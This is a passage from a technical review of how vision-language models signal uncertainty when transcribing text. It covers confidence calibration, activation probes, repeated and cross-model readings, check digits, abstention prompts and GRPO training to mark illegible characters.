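| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous also reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on the undamaged photographs, but the model made only one error there, so that figure is very weak evidence. The first four rows are better evidence, though still limited, because they have between 7 and 13 errors each.

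In severe darkness the model was guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points from the undamaged images and its token probability by about 6, while accuracy fell by 77. SmolVLM's token probabilities also failed in this condition. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model can remain confident when the evidence has disappeared. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the model the image. The multiple-choice format required an answer, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have declined if allowed to.

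Temperature scaling made this failure worse. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean images, where the model was slightly underconfident. This raised the model's typical confidence from about 90% to about 99%, close to its accuracy on those images, and reduced ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe darkness, the same temperature raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Stated confidence was the weaker signal on both food photographs and Kumar's invoices, although food photographs are very unlike pages of text and prompts differ. In the tests by Zollo and colleagues, it had an AUROC of only 0.635, even with the best of ten prompts.

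### What stated confidence depends on

A model's confidence in its reading of a difficult word may not be based on its reasoning about that word. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that Qwen3-VL-4B bases its confidence on its reasoning, and the same was true of VL-Calibration-4B, a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence. Most of the paper's questions were about maths with diagrams.

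The first experiment replaced parts of the model's written reasoning with different text and measured how much the distribution of its stated confidence changed. Replacing the description of the image barely changed the distribution in about 40% of cases for the base model and 82% to 90% for the calibrated one. Replacing the final answer had little effect in 58% to 72% of cases for the base model. Replacing the steps of the argument had a larger effect.

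Next, they hid more and more of the reasoning from the model. Average confidence fell slightly until three quarters of the reasoning was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden.

Finally, the researchers looked at places where a model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". About 22% of the base model's answers and 57% of the calibrated model's contained such a marker. The researchers asked for a confidence just before each marker and again after the sentence that followed. For the base model, the two values differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither model showed a systematic drop in confidence.

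Calibration training still improved the usual measures across ten benchmarks, with average ECE falling from 0.432 to 0.116 and AUROC rising from 0.537 to 0.764. A confidence score can therefore become more useful while depending less on the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty. A transcription model that did this might give low confidence to every reading on a bad scan, without distinguishing the wrong digit from the right ones. The experiments don't show what the confidence is based on, because the model could still see the image and the question when its reasoning was hidden.

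Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that other measures of a VLM's confidence can also change greatly under adversarial conditions while its answer stays identical.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer, and predicts whether the answer is right. To train one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, store its activations and label each answer as right or wrong. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

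Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested probes on two openly available VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B. The models answered questions about text in images, such as what a sign or a chart label says. The questions came from four collections:

- OCRBench v2, with 10,000 questions on many kinds of text;
- SEED-Bench-2-Plus, on charts, maps and web pages;
- HierText, on text in photographs and documents, with questions that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote and people checked;
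- EgoTextVQA, on videos filmed from a driver's point of view.

Some probes used hidden states, the model's internal representations at each layer, and others used its attention to each part of the input. Yao and colleagues averaged these values over all the tokens of an answer and tried three designs. A combined probe used every layer at once. A visual probe used only attention to the image. An ensemble trained one probe per layer and took a vote among the five that did best on a validation set.

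They compared the probes with eight other methods. Four needed no training: average token probability, stated confidence from 1 to 5, agreement between repeated readings, and a prompt to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Two required training the VLM itself, one to judge whether an answer was right and the other (R-Tuning) to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to it. The last two were simple formulas. SVAR adds up the attention that the first token of the answer gives to the image, and Contextual Lens measures how closely the hidden states of the answer resemble those of the image.

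The tables show abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. A dash means no result.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OCRBench | SEED-Bench | HierText | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.669 |
| Stated confidence | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.536 | 0.635 | 0.604 |
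| Repeated readings | 0.677 | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.644 | 0.646 |
| Prompt to abstain | 0.418 | 0.529 | 0.427 | 0.336 | 0.427 |
| Trained judge | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| R-Tuning | 0.680 | 0.737 | 0.467 | – | 0.628 |
| SVAR | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.464 | 0.636 | 0.573 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.573 | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.634 | 0.586 |
| Combined probe, attention | 0.594 | 0.721 | 0.628 | 0.703 | 0.662 |
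| Combined probe, hidden states | 0.781 | 0.735 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.728 |
| Visual probe | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.659 | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| Ensemble, attention | 0.729 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.676 | 0.680 |
| Ensemble, hidden states | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.750 |

| Gemma3-12B | OCRBench | SEED-Bench | HierText | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.700 | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.595 | 0.660 |
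| Stated confidence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.368 | 0.518 | 0.455 |
| Repeated readings | 0.743 | 0.735 | 0.771 | 0.608 | 0.714 |
| Prompt to abstain | 0.453 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.504 |
| Trained judge | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.607 | 0.667 |
| R-Tuning | 0.477 | 0.704 | 0.437 | – | 0.539 |
| SVAR | 0.599 | 0.566 | 0.567 | 0.505 | 0.559 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.471 | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
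| Combined probe, attention | 0.578 | 0.737 | 0.709 | – | 0.674 |
| Combined probe, hidden states | 0.747 | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.604 | 0.669 |
| Visual probe | 0.781 | 0.708 | 0.721 | – | 0.737 |
| Ensemble, attention | 0.734 | 0.704 | 0.712 | – | 0.717 |
| Ensemble, hidden states | 0.797 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.647 | 0.727 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hidden-state ensemble averaged 0.750, a relative gain of 3.9% over the trained judge, the next best method at 0.722. On Gemma3-12B, it averaged 0.727, a gain of 1.8% over repeated readings at 0.714. The visual probe averaged 0.737 on Gemma, but that figure excludes the video questions, which were the hardest for the model. Yao and colleagues claim a 7.6% gain in their abstract, but the average gain over the trained judge, the best other method across both models, is 6.3%.

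The comparison with the methods that need no training may not be entirely fair, because they were apparently scored on different questions or different answers from the probes. Yao and colleagues also report effective reliability, the share of questions a system answers correctly minus the share it answers wrongly. Subtracting this from abstention accuracy gives the model's overall error rate, which should be the same for every method on the same answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SEED-Bench, the error rate is 49.8% for token probability and repeated readings but 42.1% for the probes. The trained judge and the probes have matching error rates, so the gap between 0.722 and 0.750 is more trustworthy.

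On three of the four collections, probes on single layers did best in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. On OCRBench v2, accuracy stayed high from the early layers onwards. Yao and colleagues attribute the decline in later layers to instruction-following training, which earlier research suggests has the most effect near the output. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

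### Whether probes work on new material

Yao and colleagues say that their probes detect uncertainty in general. As evidence, they trained probes on HierText and tested them on altered versions of it. They covered the text with white boxes, added noise, asked about text that didn't exist, or inserted a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the answer. Average abstention accuracy was 0.825, higher than on the original questions. But most answers about hidden or nonexistent text are probably wrong, so a probe that simply abstained more often would also score well on those questions.

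Testing on a different collection is harder. Each row of the next table gives a method's average abstention accuracy on collections it was not trained or tuned on.

| Model and training collection | Repeated readings | Trained judge | Visual probe | Hidden-state ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, OCRBench | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 0.668 |
| Qwen, SEED-Bench | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.537 |
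| Qwen, HierText | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Qwen, video | 0.642 | 0.632 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Gemma, OCRBench | 0.694 | 0.637 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Gemma, SEED-Bench | 0.685 | 0.673 | 0.575 | 0.611 |
| Gemma, HierText | 0.685 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.586 |
| Gemma, video | 0.740 | 0.549 | – | 0.577 |

The hidden-state ensemble beat repeated readings in only one of eight rows. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings transfer best overall, but argue from the two OCRBench rows that a visual probe can do better if its training is varied enough. In the Gemma row, however, the visual probe has no score for video, where repeated readings did worst. On the two collections where both have scores, repeated readings averaged 0.749 and the visual probe 0.703. An organisation that trains a probe on invoices should therefore test it again before using it on prescriptions.

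The study also doesn't show how well probes would work on full-page transcription. The answers were short, and the probes scored each one as a whole. Averaging the activations over a 1,000-token page could hide one wrong digit, just as averaging probabilities can. A probe for transcription would probably have to score each word or field separately, with training examples labelled at that level.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses probes to address the problem of the prior. For each question, the researchers recorded a VLM's activations with the real image and with the image blacked out, then trained the probe both to tell the two apart and to predict correctness. Across five VLMs, this gave the best average calibration and discrimination of the methods they compared. This study, too, tested question answering rather than transcription. Blacking out a whole image is also a cruder change than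 smudging one digit, which leaves the rest of the page visible and may make the activations look normal.

### What commercial systems expose

With an openly available model, an organisation can record token probabilities and activations itself. With a commercial model, it is limited to what the vendor's interface returns, and an ordinary text interface doesn't return the activations a probe needs.

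Kumar obtained token probabilities from GPT-4o, including the five most likely candidates at each position. He also used AWS Textract, Amazon's OCR service, which returned a confidence score and a position for each word. Ferdous notes that Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) had to use stated confidence for GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus because they had no access to token probabilities. All of these VLMs are now old, and access to token probabilities can differ between versions from the same vendor, so a buyer has to check the exact model it plans to use.

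## Checking a transcription by reading the page again

This check only requires a system to read the same page twice and return text, so it works even when a vendor hides token probabilities and activations. A reading that the image supports should stay the same, while a guess is more likely to change because the page offers little evidence for it.

A second reading can also repeat a guess, because the model still has the prior that produced it. Another model trained on similar text may have much the same prior. When readings agree for this reason, the agreement shows only that the readers expect the same word.

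Suppose a bank form has the account number 5002716586, and a model reads it five times from slightly different versions of the image. On one scan, the sixth digit, a 1, is faint. On another, the fourth digit, a 2, is not visible, and the model is likely to fill in a 1 because most of this bank's numbers begin with 5001.

| Version of the image | Sixth digit faint | Fourth digit gone |
|---|---|---|
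| Original | 5002776586 | 5001716586 |
| Shifted left | 5002716586 | 5001716586 |
| Shifted right | 5002716586 | 5001716586 |
| Enlarged | 5002716586 | 5001716586 |
| Reduced | 5002746586 | 5001716586 |

For the faint digit, a majority vote gives the right number, although the reading from the original image alone was wrong. A rule that requires five identical readings leaves a blank. For the missing digit, both rules accept the wrong number. Because all five readings agree, that number looks safer than the correct one from the scan with the faint digit.

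Agreement between readers is less reliable the more often they make the same mistake. Suppose two readers each misread 5% of doses, and the system releases a dose only if they agree. If their errors are independent, both misread the same dose 0.25% of the time. If they write the same wrong dose in a fifth of those cases, the selective risk is about 0.06%, at a coverage of about 90%. But if a shared prior leads them to the same wrong dose in four fifths of their errors, they agree on a wrong dose 4% of the time and on the right one 94% of the time. The selective risk is then 4.1%, only slightly below the 5% risk of using one reader.

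### Asking the same model again

A model that always picks its most likely token normally returns the same text every time for the same image. To get varied readings, an organisation can have the model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The share of samples with a given reading then approximates the model's probability for that whole reading, so the prior influences it too. In the smudged-dose example, the model gave "50 mg" a probability of 0.90 when the ink had gone completely. Five samples would all read "50 mg" in 59% of such cases, and at least four would in 92%.

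*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's agreement with itself can be a poor sign of accuracy. The study tested programs that convert drawings of molecules into machine-readable structures, a task like transcription in that one wrong mark makes the result wrong. Each program read a drawing, the researchers redrew the molecule from its answer, and the program read the new drawing. One program, DECIMER, gave the same molecule again 92.2% of the time, though it had read only 37.6% of the original drawings correctly. Its self-agreement separated correct readings from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.566, close to chance. Another program, MolNexTR, gave the same molecule again only 70.1% of the time, but its self-agreement had an AUROC of 0.808.

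Repeated readings seem to work better for deciding when to abstain than for choosing a better answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents three times on each question. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

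Random sampling can also make the individual readings worse. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on OCRBench, a set of text-reading tasks scored out of 1,000. Single readings averaged 852, while votes among three random readings by the same model averaged 828. When the researchers used their own measure of agreement to choose among three random readings, scores rose by 2.1% on average, so it matters how readings are combined. In the probing study by Yao and colleagues, repeated readings were also the abstention signal that transferred best to new material.

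### The Geometric Risk Controller

Changing the image slightly is a harder test than sampling, because a reading that depends on a few stray pixels may change when they move. In *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, Gong, He and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version of the Geometric Risk Controller, a method they first published in March 2026. The method works on an image of a single word and leaves the VLM unchanged.

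1. Make four copies of the picture, each slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. The VLM reads the original and the copies with the same prompt and no random sampling.
2. Remove differences in spacing, and in capitals where the task ignores them.
3. Estimate from the marks in each picture how many characters could fit, and discard any longer reading. Abstain if fewer than three readings remain.
4. Find the most common remaining reading. Abstain if there is a tie, or if its share of the remaining readings is below 50%. A lenient setting lowers this limit to 10% and a strict one raises it to 90%.
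5. Measure how far the remaining readings are from the winner. The distance for each is the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer string, up to a maximum of 1. Abstain if the average distance is above 0.4.
6. Otherwise, release the winner.

In the account-number example, the winning reading gets three votes out of five because one digit is faint. The other two readings each differ from it in one digit out of ten, so the average distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.04. The controller releases the right number at the default setting and abstains at the strict one. It releases the wrong number from the other scan at every setting.

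The distance limit has little effect at the default setting. If three of five readings agree and the other two have nothing in common with them, the average distance is 2/5, exactly at the limit. The limit can cause an abstention only when one reading has failed the length screen and, of the other four, two agree and the remaining two differ from them and from each other.

Gong and colleagues tested the controller on three VLMs. The effect was largest for LLaVA-Phi3, a small model prone to runaway output, when it read the 3,000 pictures of words in the IIIT5K collection. A gross error is a reading with a CER of at least 200%, usually because the model has written far more than the picture contains. Gross errors fell from 33.7 to 0.3 per thousand readings, or from about 101 words to one. Coverage was 89.5%, and the five readings took 4.5 times as long as one. With three views, the method took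 2.7 times as long and covered 85.4%. Seven views took 6.3 times as long and gave no further benefit on this collection.

The next table shows which parts of the method mattered for LLaVA-Phi3 and how the method compares with a threshold on average token probability.

| Method | Coverage | Mean CER of released readings |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, always released | 100% | 110.5% |
| Token-probability threshold | 90.0% | 30.9% |
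| Vote and distance limit, no length screen | 95.3% | 21.8% |
| Length screen, no vote or distance limit | 91.8% | 11.2% |
| Full controller | 89.5% | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from discarding readings that are too long to fit. Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried abstaining based on length, on pages of Greek and lines of Arabic, but this did not improve any model's median error rate. The results are compatible because runaway output is rare, so it greatly affects the mean but not the median. In their Greek test, olmOCR got stuck repeating text on only 1.1% of pages.

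Ordinary misreadings can remain even when gross errors are rare. The readings that the controller released for LLaVA-Phi3 had almost no gross errors, but their mean CER was still 8.4%. At the default setting, the controller releases any misreading that is short enough to fit and that most of the views share. Gong and colleagues call the main remaining failure "stable-but-wrong consensus", as with the missing digit. Better models also gain less from the controller. For GLM-OCR, a VLM built for OCR, mean CER on the same pictures fell from 6.3% to 4.0% and gross errors fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per thousand.

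The tests used only cropped words, many of them from signs and other photographed scenes. Five readings of a full page would rarely match exactly, so a version for full pages would have to align them and vote on each line or field. The length screen sets only an upper limit, so the method would not detect a paragraph that the model skipped in all five views. Gong and colleagues say that wider use would need checks that link each piece of text to a region of the image.

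### Deciding when two readings agree

Some question-answering methods group answers by meaning before measuring agreement. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) lists semantic entropy among them. Semantic entropy counts "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as one answer, which makes sense when only the fact matters.

Grouping transcriptions by meaning can hide the errors that matter most. "Take 2.5 mg at night" and "Take 25 mg at night" are similar sentences, so software that compares meanings may group them together. It also treats a faithful copy of a misspelling and a silently corrected version as equal, because they mean the same thing.

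Zhang and colleagues make the same objection. On text-reading tasks, their method scored 67.2 and a method that groups by meaning scored 64.5. But they also report 67.2 for a version of their method that compares meanings, so these scores don't settle the question. They recommend edit distance for tasks that need exact characters.

Comparing raw strings can be too strict, however, since "2.5mg" and "2.5 mg" are both acceptable in a prescription. One molecule can likewise have several valid text codes, so Guan and colleagues converted each code to a standard identifier before comparing. A transcription system can similarly remove line breaks and extra spaces, provided it keeps every letter, digit and decimal point.

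### Asking different models

Different models are less likely to share a mistake than repeated runs of one model. Guan and colleagues compared four programs on 263 drawings from chemistry journals.

| Rule | Coverage | Share of released answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Best single program, always answer | 100% | 70.7% |
| Vote of four, always answer | 100% | 74.5% |
| At least two agree | 81.7% | 88.8% |
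| At least three agree | 52.1% | 98.5% |

The number of programs that agreed had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.666 for one program's confidence in its own answers. As with repeated runs, the vote alone adds little, because it can only choose among answers the programs gave. The large gain comes from abstaining. With the same rule of three, between 95.8% and 99.2% of answers were right across four collections. Even 99.2% is below the 99.9% needed for a dose in the earlier example.

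The programs also agreed on answers that were not whole molecules, so a check for agreement alone would have accepted them. When Guan and colleagues ran the system on a large archive of papers and relaxed a rule about valid structures, it accepted 2,193 more answers, all of which were fragments or contained placeholders.

Language models can share far more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company or if they are more accurate. Agreement between models may therefore become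 a weaker check as they improve.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models share errors, because they offer only a few wrong options, while a transcriber can write almost any string. On the unreadable microfilm from Uruguay, different VLMs filled the same patch with different words, so comparing their transcriptions would have exposed the guesses. Shared errors are more likely where one wrong reading is far more plausible than the others, such as a drug's usual dose when the page gives a different one, or the correct spelling of a word the page misspells.

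A second model can judge the first model's transcription against the page image, or it can transcribe the page again so that software can compare the two versions. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 PDF pages that people had sorted into four quality bands. They used F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of pages placed in a band that belong there) with recall (the share of the band's pages that the method finds). Transcribing again did better overall, scoring 48.0 to 51.3 against 36.1 to 40.0 for judging. But a system that releases pages automatically most needs to recognise the near-perfect ones, and for those pages GPT-4o scored 72.1 as a judge and 57.3 when transcribing again.

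A judge may do better with specific instructions. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for making training data. A second VLM checks each transcription against the page using a list of rules, such as that table cells must hold the right values. When a transcription breaks a rule, the VLM corrects it. The correction is still a VLM's reading, so the prior can influence it too.

### An older OCR engine beside a VLM

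An older OCR engine has little or no language prior, so its errors should rarely match a VLM's. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares TrOCR, a recogniser that stays close to the shapes of the letters, with a general-purpose VLM. TrOCR tended to make local errors that could spread along a damaged line, while the VLM produced plausible text but sometimes silently modernised or regularised it. If one system outputs "Z;S" for a smudged dose and the other outputs "5", the disagreement identifies a place to check.

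The second engine has to be accurate enough for its disagreements with the first to be a useful sign of error. On the Arabic books that Karamolegkou and colleagues used, Tesseract had a median word error rate of 77.8%, so its output would have differed from a VLM's on most words, whether or not the VLM was right. Kraken, an older-style engine trained on similar books, had a rate of 18.2% and beat every VLM in the test.

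Bad scans make this worse, and they are where a second reader is most needed. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested question answering on artificially degraded documents. With Tesseract as the reader, the answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244, and the system no longer cited any printed labels correctly. A VLM still scored 0.756, partly because it restored the labels from their usual pattern. On real scans, the same VLM got only 17.6% of answers right.

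An OCR engine's output can also help a VLM find errors. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding it to the prompt raised a large judge's score from 0.264 to 0.303, on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect. A smaller detector improved from 0.331 to 0.342. Both gains are small, and the judge still detected errors poorly.

To save time, a system can call the slower reader only when the faster one's output looks unreliable. *BLPR* (Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues, 2026) does this for Bolivian licence plates. A fast detector finds each character and gives it a confidence score. The system calls a VLM, Gemma3 4B, if the detector finds fewer than six characters or if the lowest score is less than 15% of the highest. It called the VLM for 34.9% of the 470 test plates. In the table, precision is the share of returned characters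 that are right, and recall is the share of the plate's characters that the system finds.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0.927 | 0.713 | 0.806 | 34 ms |
| VLM only | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 1,067 ms |
| Detector, then VLM if unsure | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 402 ms |

The combination beat either reader alone, mainly because the VLM supplied characters that the detector had missed. Precision fell slightly, so some missing characters were replaced with wrong ones. That is a bad exchange if a wrong plate leads to a fine for the wrong driver, since a plate that is too short is visibly incomplete. The system also never abstains, because the VLM's answer replaces the detector's. Releasing a reading only when the two match would probably raise precision and lower coverage. Neither design helps when the detector is wrong but has high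 confidence, because the system then never calls the VLM.

### Checks from outside the image

Some documents contain information that can expose an error without another look at the page. Many identification numbers end in a check digit, which a formula computes from the other digits. Suppose the bank in the example uses the Luhn formula, as payment cards do. Starting from the right, one doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The correct number, 5002716586, gives

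6 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 30.

All five readings agreed on 5001716586, but the formula gives 29 for that number, so it fails the check. The formula catches any single-digit error, however plausible the wrong digit looks, but about one in ten numbers with several random errors will pass.

The Luhn formula can miss a mistake that VLMs make. *Render Before Reading* (2026) includes a long account number with six zeros in a row, cleanly printed by software. GPT-5.4 mini dropped one of the zeros and Grok 4.3 added two. Comparing the two transcriptions would have revealed the problem. The Luhn formula would miss the two extra zeros, because they add nothing to the total and don't change which of the other digits are doubled. Checking the number's length would catch them.

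A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. Each of the ten positions in 5001716586 has exactly one replacement that makes the total a multiple of 10, so a system that repairs the number this way is guessing again. If the system had marked the missing digit as a gap, only a 2 would fit. An editor following TEI would record that 2 as supplied, since nobody read it on the page.

Totals work in a similar way. If an invoice lists 120.00, 45.50 and 18.00 with a total of 183.50, misreading 45.50 as 46.50 or dropping a row means the amounts no longer add up to the total. Jin and colleagues included consistency checks like this in the score that let them approve far more fields than the VLMs' stated confidences did. These checks can't catch errors in names and descriptions, and they miss errors in amounts that cancel each other out.

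The document may also be wrong. If the person who wrote the invoice made an addition error, a faithful transcription will fail the check. When the check fails, someone should therefore reread the page rather than let the system change the amounts until they add up, which would be a silent correction.

Lists of valid drugs and doses are weaker against a VLM's typical errors. A list would reject an older engine's "Z;S" and might flag "warfarin 25 mg", but it would accept either 2.5 mg or 5 mg, since both are ordinary doses of warfarin. A fluent guess will usually be on the list because the model's prior favours the same values. Format rules also miss plausible errors. The *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audit used them to flag regions whose text did not fit their label, such as a telephone number without digits or a city made up only of digits. These rules can catch a value in the wrong field,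 but they can't detect an incorrect telephone number that is correctly formatted.

Detecting omissions requires a record of how much text there should be. PDFs made on a computer usually store their text as characters, and the system in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* compares each transcription with that stored text to check for missing text. String matching can check quotations in the same way when a text version of the source exists. Any stored text in a scanned PDF usually comes from an earlier OCR program's reading of the image, so it may have gaps too.

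## Prompting and training models to mark what they cannot read

Thresholds, probes and repeated readings are external checks on a transcription. A model can also mark doubtful text as it writes, which takes only one reading and puts the mark where the problem is. An organisation can ask for these marks in the prompt, or a developer can train the model to make them.

### Asking a model to abstain

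Changing a prompt takes almost no effort. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) tested abstention prompts on image classification, where a model chooses one label for a whole picture. Adding a single instruction made VLMs much more reliable on ordinary photographs, but not on specialist images such as galaxies.

In an earlier preprint of the study, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), Wang and Nalisnick added increasing amounts of noise to 1,000 photographs and asked several VLMs to sort them into ten categories. They used a short prompt and a longer version with an instruction to return "unknown" if an image was ambiguous and the model could not classify it confidently. With the short prompt, accuracy fell as the noise increased. With the longer one, the models returned "unknown" more often as the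 noise increased, and they were much more accurate on the images they did label.

With the short prompt, three smaller models labeled a very noisy picture of a cat as a dog, a person and an automobile, respectively. All three switched to "unknown" when the prompt allowed that answer. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, rejected all ten categories even with the short prompt.

In another example, Wang and Nalisnick showed a small Qwen model a random line drawing and asked whether "this electrocardiogram" was normal or abnormal. The model called it normal and described the waves of a heartbeat. When the prompt allowed "unknown", the same model recognised that the drawing was not an electrocardiogram. They suggest that the model guessed because it followed its instructions too strictly. The prompt "Extract all text" may have a similar effect on a transcription model, because it gives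 the model no option for illegible text.

The galaxy images show a limit of this approach. A model can report an ambiguity only if it detects one, and detecting it can take specialist knowledge. To test whether a VLM detects ambiguity, Wang and Nalisnick had it describe the same image several times with random sampling. Its descriptions varied more for a noisy photograph than for a clean one, but they varied little for a galaxy whose spiral arms human annotators disagreed about. Varied descriptions therefore suggest that a prompt to abstain will work, and the test doesn't require anyone to check answers. An archive could try this with samples of a difficult handwriting style, although a strong prior can also make transcriptions agree.

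Models seem to find it harder to mark what they cannot read in transcription than in classification. Most VLMs ignored the instruction to write "[ilegible]" when transcribing the Uruguayan microfilm, and a prompt to answer "I don't know" did poorly in the probing study by Yao and colleagues. In the classification task, heavy noise covers the whole photograph and is easy to detect, and "unknown" is one of only eleven possible answers. On a page, the damage may cover one word in an otherwise sharp paragraph, and the model has to interrupt a fluent sentence to mark it.

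A prompt also can't set a precise confidence threshold. Telling a model to leave a gap whenever it is less than 99.9% sure of a dose does little good if its stated confidence barely changes with its accuracy.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Training can make a model more likely to write the mark in the right place. Researchers have mostly used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. For each page, GRPO works as follows.

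1. The model writes several transcriptions, using random sampling.
2. A program scores each transcription. The score is called the reward.
3. The program compares each reward *rᵢ* with the rest of the group, which gives the advantage *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. Training adjusts the model to make transcriptions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

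He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, write the quantity that training maximises as the average, over the group, of

[π(*oᵢ* | *q*) / π_old(*oᵢ* | *q*)] × *Aᵢ* − *k* × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*q* is the page and the prompt, and *oᵢ* is one of the transcriptions. π is the probability under the model in training, and π_old is the probability under the version that generated the group. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself, π_ref, and the constant *k* sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty helps the model keep its general abilities while it learns the new task. GRPO compares the outputs with each other, so it doesn't need the second model that older methods train to judge each output.

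What the model learns depends on the reward. Suppose the model writes the four versions of the smudged prescription from the introduction, and the reward is 1 minus the character error rate.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| warfarin 2.5 mg daily | 1.00 | +1.16 |
| warfarin 5 mg daily | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| warfarin daily | 0.67 | −0.46 |
| warfarin [illegible] mg daily | 0.48 | −1.39 |

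Training on these rewards makes the doubled dose more likely and the marked gap less likely. A reward that only counts whether the line is right also encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and a gap is never rewarded. The developers of olmOCR-2-7B trained it with GRPO on pass-or-fail tests of its output. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the model's errors on scrambled words were more likely than any other system's to restore the original word. The training may have contributed, but nobody has compared the model with a version trained on a different reward.

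GRPO also can't reinforce something the model never does, so if none of the transcriptions in a group has a marked gap, no reward can make gaps more likely. Developers therefore usually begin with a "cold start", fine-tuning the model on examples that already have the marks they want.

### Three levels of legibility

He et al., a team mostly from the technology company ByteDance, trained a model to leave out characters it cannot read. They also built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of questions about damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions, with 2,000 training examples and 400 test examples. They added the damage themselves, for instance by blurring or covering part of an answer. VLMs then judged whether each damaged character was still visible, and human experts settled disagreements.

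Their method sorts characters into three classes, illustrated with a damaged image of the word "Beautiful".

| Legibility | Characters | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | B, a, u, f, u, l | Copy them |
| Partly hidden, but a person could recognise it | e | Identify it as damaged, but copy it |
| Unrecognisable | t, i | Put a space in their place |

The reward compares three parts of the model's answer with the correct versions: the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. For each part, the program calculates

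similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer string),

and the reward is a weighted sum of the three similarities. The paper's formal equation also lowers the reward when certain counts are wrong, although its pseudocode has no such term. Because the correct final text has a space where a character is unrecognisable, a model that guesses the hidden "ti" loses marks even if the guess is right. Ordinary character error rate would have rewarded it.

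For the cold start, He and colleagues made images of words in random fonts with varying damage. GPT-4o described the images in text, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote step-by-step reasoning about the descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this reasoning and then trained it with GRPO. The scores below are average similarities on the benchmark, as percentages.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
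|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning and GRPO | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

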